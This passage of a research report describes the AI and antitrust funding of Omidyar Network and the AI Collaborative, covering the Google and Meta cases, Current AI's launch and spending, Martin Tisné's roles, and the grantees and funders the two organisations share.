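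In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had an illegal monopoly but did not make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides have appealed. They asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, Law360 reported. The government wants to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding, arguing that it won its customers by competing fairly.

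The FTC lost to Meta at trial in 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the company was not a monopoly. The FTC, which had defined the market as "personal social networking services", is asking an appeals court to revive the case, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Meta replied that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, as MediaPost reported in August. If people mostly watch videos from strangers, a market defined by keeping up with friends no longer describes what Meta sells. The 2020 paper relied on a similar definition, and its prediction that little would change now looks wrong.

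Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that federal agencies have failed in all three of their attempts so far to break up large technology companies. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### Who received antitrust grants?

Omidyar Network's clearest antitrust grantee is the American Economic Liberties Project, a Washington group that campaigns against concentrated corporate power. Kindora's *Omidyar Network Fund*, an entry in a grants directory based on tax filings, lists a $350,000 grant to the group from Omidyar Network's charity. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, but the charity probably paid it in 2024, because Kindora's figures for the charity's assets and annual giving match the 2024 tax return.

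The grant was a little under 1% of the charity's giving for the year. It was for general operations, so the group could spend it on any of its work, including campaigns unrelated to technology.

Omidyar Network has probably spent more on antitrust than this, because Kindora lists no recent grant below $250,000 and the charity's median grant is $100,000. The AI Now Institute and Economic Security Project Action also received competition grants, of undisclosed amounts, as part of the $30 million AI programme.

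The charity's return also leaves out anything Omidyar Network's company spent, including on lobbying. *Inside the Omidyar Network, New Thinking About a Changed World* (2019) reported that Omidyar Network planned to give more to 501(c)(4) groups, nonprofits that may lobby for legislation.

There is no evidence that the AI Collaborative has funded antitrust work. It did not exist when the roadmaps came out. The Omidyar Group's descriptions of it do not mention antitrust, but they are too short to rule out a grant. Its known response to concentrated power is to support open AI tools.

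### Current policy and AI markets

Omidyar Network's current policy supports antitrust enforcement when monopolies obstruct competitors, limit consumers' choice and safety, or stop innovating. An earlier page, *Responsible Technology*, was blunter about competition: "We must rein in big tech's power". Omidyar Network funds groups that seek new laws and stronger enforcement in Washington, the states and Europe, and helps smaller companies explain to policymakers how larger ones affect their business. It also publishes a list of policy endorsements.

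The Google case shows why a funder might work in all three places. Seventeen states joined the Justice Department's lawsuit, and European regulators may go further than the American court did. The European Commission holds that only a sale of part of Google's advertising business would fix the problem, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

Omidyar Network wants to prevent large technology companies from dominating AI. It supports publicly owned computing power and data, so that start-ups and researchers depend less on the largest companies. Its policy page quotes the AI Now Institute's warning that Big Tech is moving from "surveillance monopolies to AI monopolies".

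American judges have so far been more inclined to see AI as a source of competition. Brinkema cited AI's possible disruption of online advertising as one reason not to break up Google. Montoya says Mehta reasoned similarly about search, and thinks events have proved Mehta wrong. AI may well weaken Google's older products, but Google is also a leading AI developer and could dominate the next market.

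### Does a billionaire's money distort enforcement?

Money from one donor can make an argument look more widely shared than it is. In 2020, an Omidyar Network adviser co-wrote the roadmaps, then promoted one of them in the Senate. Public Knowledge helped with the research, then recommended the Facebook paper to enforcers. An official who heard from all of them might have thought several independent experts agreed.

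The defence is that this was done openly. The papers identify Dinielli as an Omidyar Network adviser, thank Public Knowledge, and cite public evidence that critics could check. The government then had to prove its claims before judges, who accepted much of the case against Google and rejected the one against Meta. According to the 2019 profile, Pierre Omidyar stayed out of daily grant decisions but helped set the overall strategy.

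This is a good answer to the charge that Omidyar bought a verdict. It is less convincing about the choice of targets, because courts only test the cases officials bring, and donors can influence which companies get attention. That concern is weaker for Google and Facebook, since both investigations came first.

The concern is stronger for AI because Google and Meta compete with Anthropic, and restricting them could make Omidyar Network's Anthropic shares more valuable.

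## How do the two organisations divide the work, and what do they share?

The AI Collaborative works mostly through international partnerships, while Omidyar Network concentrates on policy, competition, workers and investment in the United States. Neither appears to have published an agreement to divide the work this way. The split is inferred from how they describe themselves and what they have funded, and there are exceptions on both sides. They share some history and several funding partners, but there is no known case of both giving a direct grant to the same organisation.

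### Current AI

The AI Collaborative's largest known project is the nonprofit Current AI, which began on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris with $400 million in commitments. The MacArthur Foundation, a founding partner, said the aim was to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

The launch release, MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), lists seven core partners: the AI Collaborative, the French government, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that France committed €100 million, about a quarter of the initial total. The release does not give the AI Collaborative's share.

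Some of the other backers may not have given any money. Eight governments besides France, including those of Chile, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, committed to "supporting the partnership", which does not necessarily mean funding it. Eleven technology executives and investors signed an open letter supporting it. Several run companies that could benefit from public datasets and open tools, including Mistral, a French AI developer, and Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

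Current AI has three areas of work:

- **Data.** It wants to open up valuable datasets in fields such as health care, education and the media, especially data that reflects local needs.
- **Openness.** It promotes standards and tools that other people can inspect and adapt.
- **Accountability.** It supports better methods for auditing AI systems and involving the public in decisions about them.

Martin Tisné, the AI Collaborative's chief executive, told Kahn that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, holds back AI for the public good. Much of the information that could help researchers cure cancer or analyse government policy is not on the internet. Governments often hold it, but they would have to protect people's privacy before letting others use it. Tisné also wanted Current AI to support small models built for particular tasks, which use less energy and are easier to check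 for discrimination.

Tisné set out the political case a year later in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay on the website of the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. He divides AI into four layers: infrastructure (chips and cloud computing), models, data and applications. He thinks only the United States and China can hope to control all four, so other countries should, in his view, share open models, data and tools, and develop at home only what they need to own. He compares this to the Non-Aligned Movement, the countries that tried to stay neutral in the Cold War.

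Tisné argues that a country is sovereign over AI when it is resilient, even if it owns few of the parts. Open tools make it less dependent on the choices of a few suppliers. He also believes that models of similar ability have become nearly interchangeable for most public purposes, so local data and well-designed products matter more than having a national model.

The argument is strongest for uses such as translation or advice to farmers, where a modest model may be good enough. It is weaker for hardware, because open software still needs chips and cloud services that only a few companies sell. Tisné accepts that countries need some computing power and that the most advanced models still differ in important ways.

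### Tisné's several roles

Tisné founded Current AI and chairs its board, according to the Groupe d'études géopolitiques. He also runs one of its funders. At the Paris summit he was special envoy for public interest AI for the French government, which was putting in €100 million.

Tisné's several positions probably helped him bring the partnership together. They also mean that the chief executive of the AI Collaborative chairs the board of an organisation it funds. This is common when a philanthropy sets up a new nonprofit, and the usual safeguard is for that person to stay out of funding decisions. It is unclear whether Tisné does so.

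### What Current AI has done so far

In July 2025, five months after its launch, Current AI was still advertising for its first chief executive, in a post that Tisné shared on Bluesky. It later hired Ayah Bdeir, who had led AI strategy at Mozilla.

Current AI built its first product, a prototype device, with Bhashini, an Indian government programme for language technology, and showed it at the AI summit in India in February 2026. The device runs several AI models without an internet connection and supports more than 22 languages, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026). Users can ask questions aloud in their own language, and the data stays on the device. The invitation, Current AI & Kalpa Impact's *Making AI for everyone*, described the device as a platform on which communities could create their own tools. A demonstration cannot establish how accurate the device's answers are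 or how many people would use it.

Stanciuc reported that by July 2026 Current AI had "just started spending". Commitments stood at just over $400 million, close to the launch figure and about 16% of the five-year goal of $2.5 billion, although almost a year and a half had passed. Bdeir said the backers expected no financial return.

### The AI Collaborative's other grants

The AI Collaborative also funds Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI. The grant supports the Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium, or PAIRS, which brings together people who try to involve the public in how developers build AI and governments regulate it. Connected by Data's *Scaling Participatory AI Research and Practice* describes three tasks:

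- It would organise events around the Indian summit, then help other groups hold their own during the year.
- It would develop a permanent structure for PAIRS, with its own governance and fundraising.
- It would invite decision-makers to major AI meetings and show them how public participation works in practice.

Connected by Data does not give the amount of the grant. The grant fits the AI Collaborative's original purpose of giving the public a voice in AI regulation, so the AI Collaborative has continued that work alongside its newer interest in building AI.

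A second documented recipient is the European AI & Society Fund, a pooled fund that supports nonprofits across Europe. The AI Collaborative is one of 18 partners that together provided €10 million in 18 months, according to the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The fund chooses the grantees, whose work on regulation and corporate power has included campaigning against biometric surveillance, exposing Big Tech's hold on AI and opposing the rapid spread of data centres.

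### Where the two differ

| | Omidyar Network | AI Collaborative |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | Mainly the United States, with some attention to Europe | Mainly Europe and international projects |
| Partners | American foundations, nonprofits, unions and start-ups | Governments, technology companies, foundations and European nonprofits |
| Tools | Grants, investments in companies and policy advocacy | Grants, contributions to joint funds and new partnerships |
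| Subjects | Competition, workers, online safety, corporate behaviour and AI governance | Open data and tools, public participation and AI governance |

Investment is the clearest difference. Omidyar Network can buy shares through its company, and its staff sometimes join the boards of technology companies. There is no evidence that the AI Collaborative does either. Omidyar Network also tends to make fairly small awards, and reports an average of $205,000 for 2023 and 2024.

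The two organisations also cover different subjects. Omidyar Network's strategy excludes the use of technology in particular fields such as health care and education, but the AI Collaborative can support this work. Current AI, for example, wants to open up datasets in both fields.

Omidyar Network has backed antitrust action against Google, while the AI Collaborative works with the company as a core partner of Current AI. But Tisné wrote in 2026 that "monopolies kill innovation" and that countries should escape the influence of the technology giants.

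Accepting Google's money may still be justified, because public datasets and open tools could help its competitors. But Current AI could become reluctant to fund work that would hurt a major donor. This is most likely to happen in its accountability programme, since auditors may want to examine Google's own models.

### Where the division breaks down

Omidyar Network has worked internationally for much of its history. It joined the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA), a group of governments, international organisations and nonprofits that promotes open technology for development. The alliance's *Omidyar Network joins as a member of the DPGA* reports that it provided $7 million for work in ten countries on MOSIP, open-source software that governments use to build national identity systems. The Philippines and Morocco were already introducing the system. Jawando moderated two of the international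 events that promoted this kind of infrastructure in 2021.

That example is weak evidence about the present because Omidyar Network narrowed its strategy in 2024. It now says it will not support digital technology in service of the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which is the alliance's main purpose. Other examples are closer to its current work. It funds groups that seek stronger competition rules in Europe. One of its associates also belongs to an expert group on AI investment at the OECD, an international economic organisation, according to his OECD profile, *Jerome Nicolai*.

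The best counter-example is *Omidyar Network*, a later entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's list of members' activities. It describes Omidyar Network's plans to support open datasets for training AI and to coordinate donors around the world who fund them. Current AI's data programme covers almost the same subject. The entry gives EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open AI models and datasets, as an example of an organisation to support.

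The same entry is the most direct evidence that the two Omidyar organisations have planned joint work. Omidyar Network intended to work with Mozilla, the AI Collaborative and "OFAI", apparently the Open Forum on AI, to promote open-source principles in public AI investment. It also wanted to help shape an "International Fund for Public AI".

The plan sounds very much like Current AI and may describe an early stage of it. However, the entry has no date, does not mention Current AI and still marks the work as "planning". Omidyar Network is also not on Current AI's list of launch partners. It may have given advice but no money, or the plan may never have been carried out.

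Another possible exception is *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, which Harris and Deb wrote for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They argued that many of AI's problems are global and that regulators in most countries have fallen behind. Deb could be Anamitra Deb of Omidyar Network, but a shared surname is not enough to establish it. Even if they are the same person, the paper would show only that one employee was interested in international governance, not that Omidyar Network had adopted the proposal.

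The AI Collaborative also does some work outside its apparent territory. Tisné sits on the board of an American nonprofit, the Partnership on AI, and the European pooled fund pays for campaigns on corporate power. Both organisations want public alternatives to private AI. Omidyar Network calls for "public options" in its American policy priorities, and Current AI is trying to build a global one.

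The two organisations differ more in their methods and locations than in their aims. The Omidyar Group describes each one separately and does not assign them different parts of AI policy. Luminate adds to the overlap, because it funds work on technology and human rights around the world, especially outside the West. An informal understanding among the three is quite possible, since they have the same founders and some of their staff have worked together.

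### People

Tisné is the clearest personal connection. He had joined Omidyar Network by 2014, according to his conference biography from that year, and he discussed the 2017 AI ethics fund on television, according to Luminate's page about the interview. He was therefore involved in the Omidyars' AI funding more than six years before he took charge of the AI Collaborative.

He later became a managing director of Luminate, where he ran its data and digital rights programme, its European work and its policy advocacy, according to a biography by Silicon Flatirons, a technology policy centre at the University of Colorado. He rose to vice president before leaving for the AI Collaborative in 2023.

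Tisné's earlier career also helps to explain the AI Collaborative's approach. Before joining Omidyar Network, he founded a group of donors interested in government transparency and co-founded the Open Government Partnership with the Obama White House. The partnership brought governments together with outside groups and had 65 members by 2014. Current AI similarly combines governments, donors and technical experts, and Tisné again helped to set it up around an international meeting.

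There is no evidence that the two organisations currently share staff or directors. Fanny Hidvégi, the AI Collaborative's policy director, spoke for it when the European fund announced its €10 million. Neither she nor Tisné appears to hold a post at Omidyar Network, but ruling out any overlap would require a full list of the AI Collaborative's employees and directors.

### Grantees and funding partners

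The two organisations may appear to share a grantee when their links to it are quite different, as with the Partnership on AI.

Partnership on AI's *Our Team* lists Tisné as a board member and gives his affiliation as the AI Collaborative. Other directors come from companies including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. Board membership lets Tisné help oversee the organisation, but does not show that the AI Collaborative funds it.

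Omidyar Network's connection is financial, through the $500,000 grant from Humanity AI in May 2026. The money came from the coalition's pooled fund, not from Omidyar Network alone. The AI Collaborative was not one of the ten founders of Humanity AI named by Partnership on AI (2026), and there is no evidence that it contributed to the grant.

The Ford Foundation helped found Humanity AI, and one of its staff, Lori McGlinchey, sits on the Partnership on AI's board. Ford's connection to both is more direct than Omidyar's, which runs through two separate organisations.

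Omidyar Network may also have funded the Partnership on AI directly. The Datasphere Initiative, a data governance nonprofit, lists the Partnership on AI among Omidyar Network's known grantees. Even if the list is right, the Partnership would be a shared grantee only if the AI Collaborative had also funded it.

Among the other documented recipients, Connected by Data has a direct grant from the AI Collaborative but no known grant from Omidyar Network. The AI Now Institute received money from Omidyar Network's $30 million programme and later from Humanity AI, but has no known grant from the AI Collaborative. Both organisations may fund the European AI & Society Fund, but its announcement does not list all 18 partners.

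Shared funders are much easier to document. MacArthur and Ford support both Current AI and Humanity AI, so they fund work alongside both Omidyar organisations. MacArthur is especially close to Omidyar Network because the two co-chair Humanity AI. Reid Hoffman is another link. He gave to the 2017 ethics fund alongside Omidyar Network and signed the open letter supporting Current AI in 2025.
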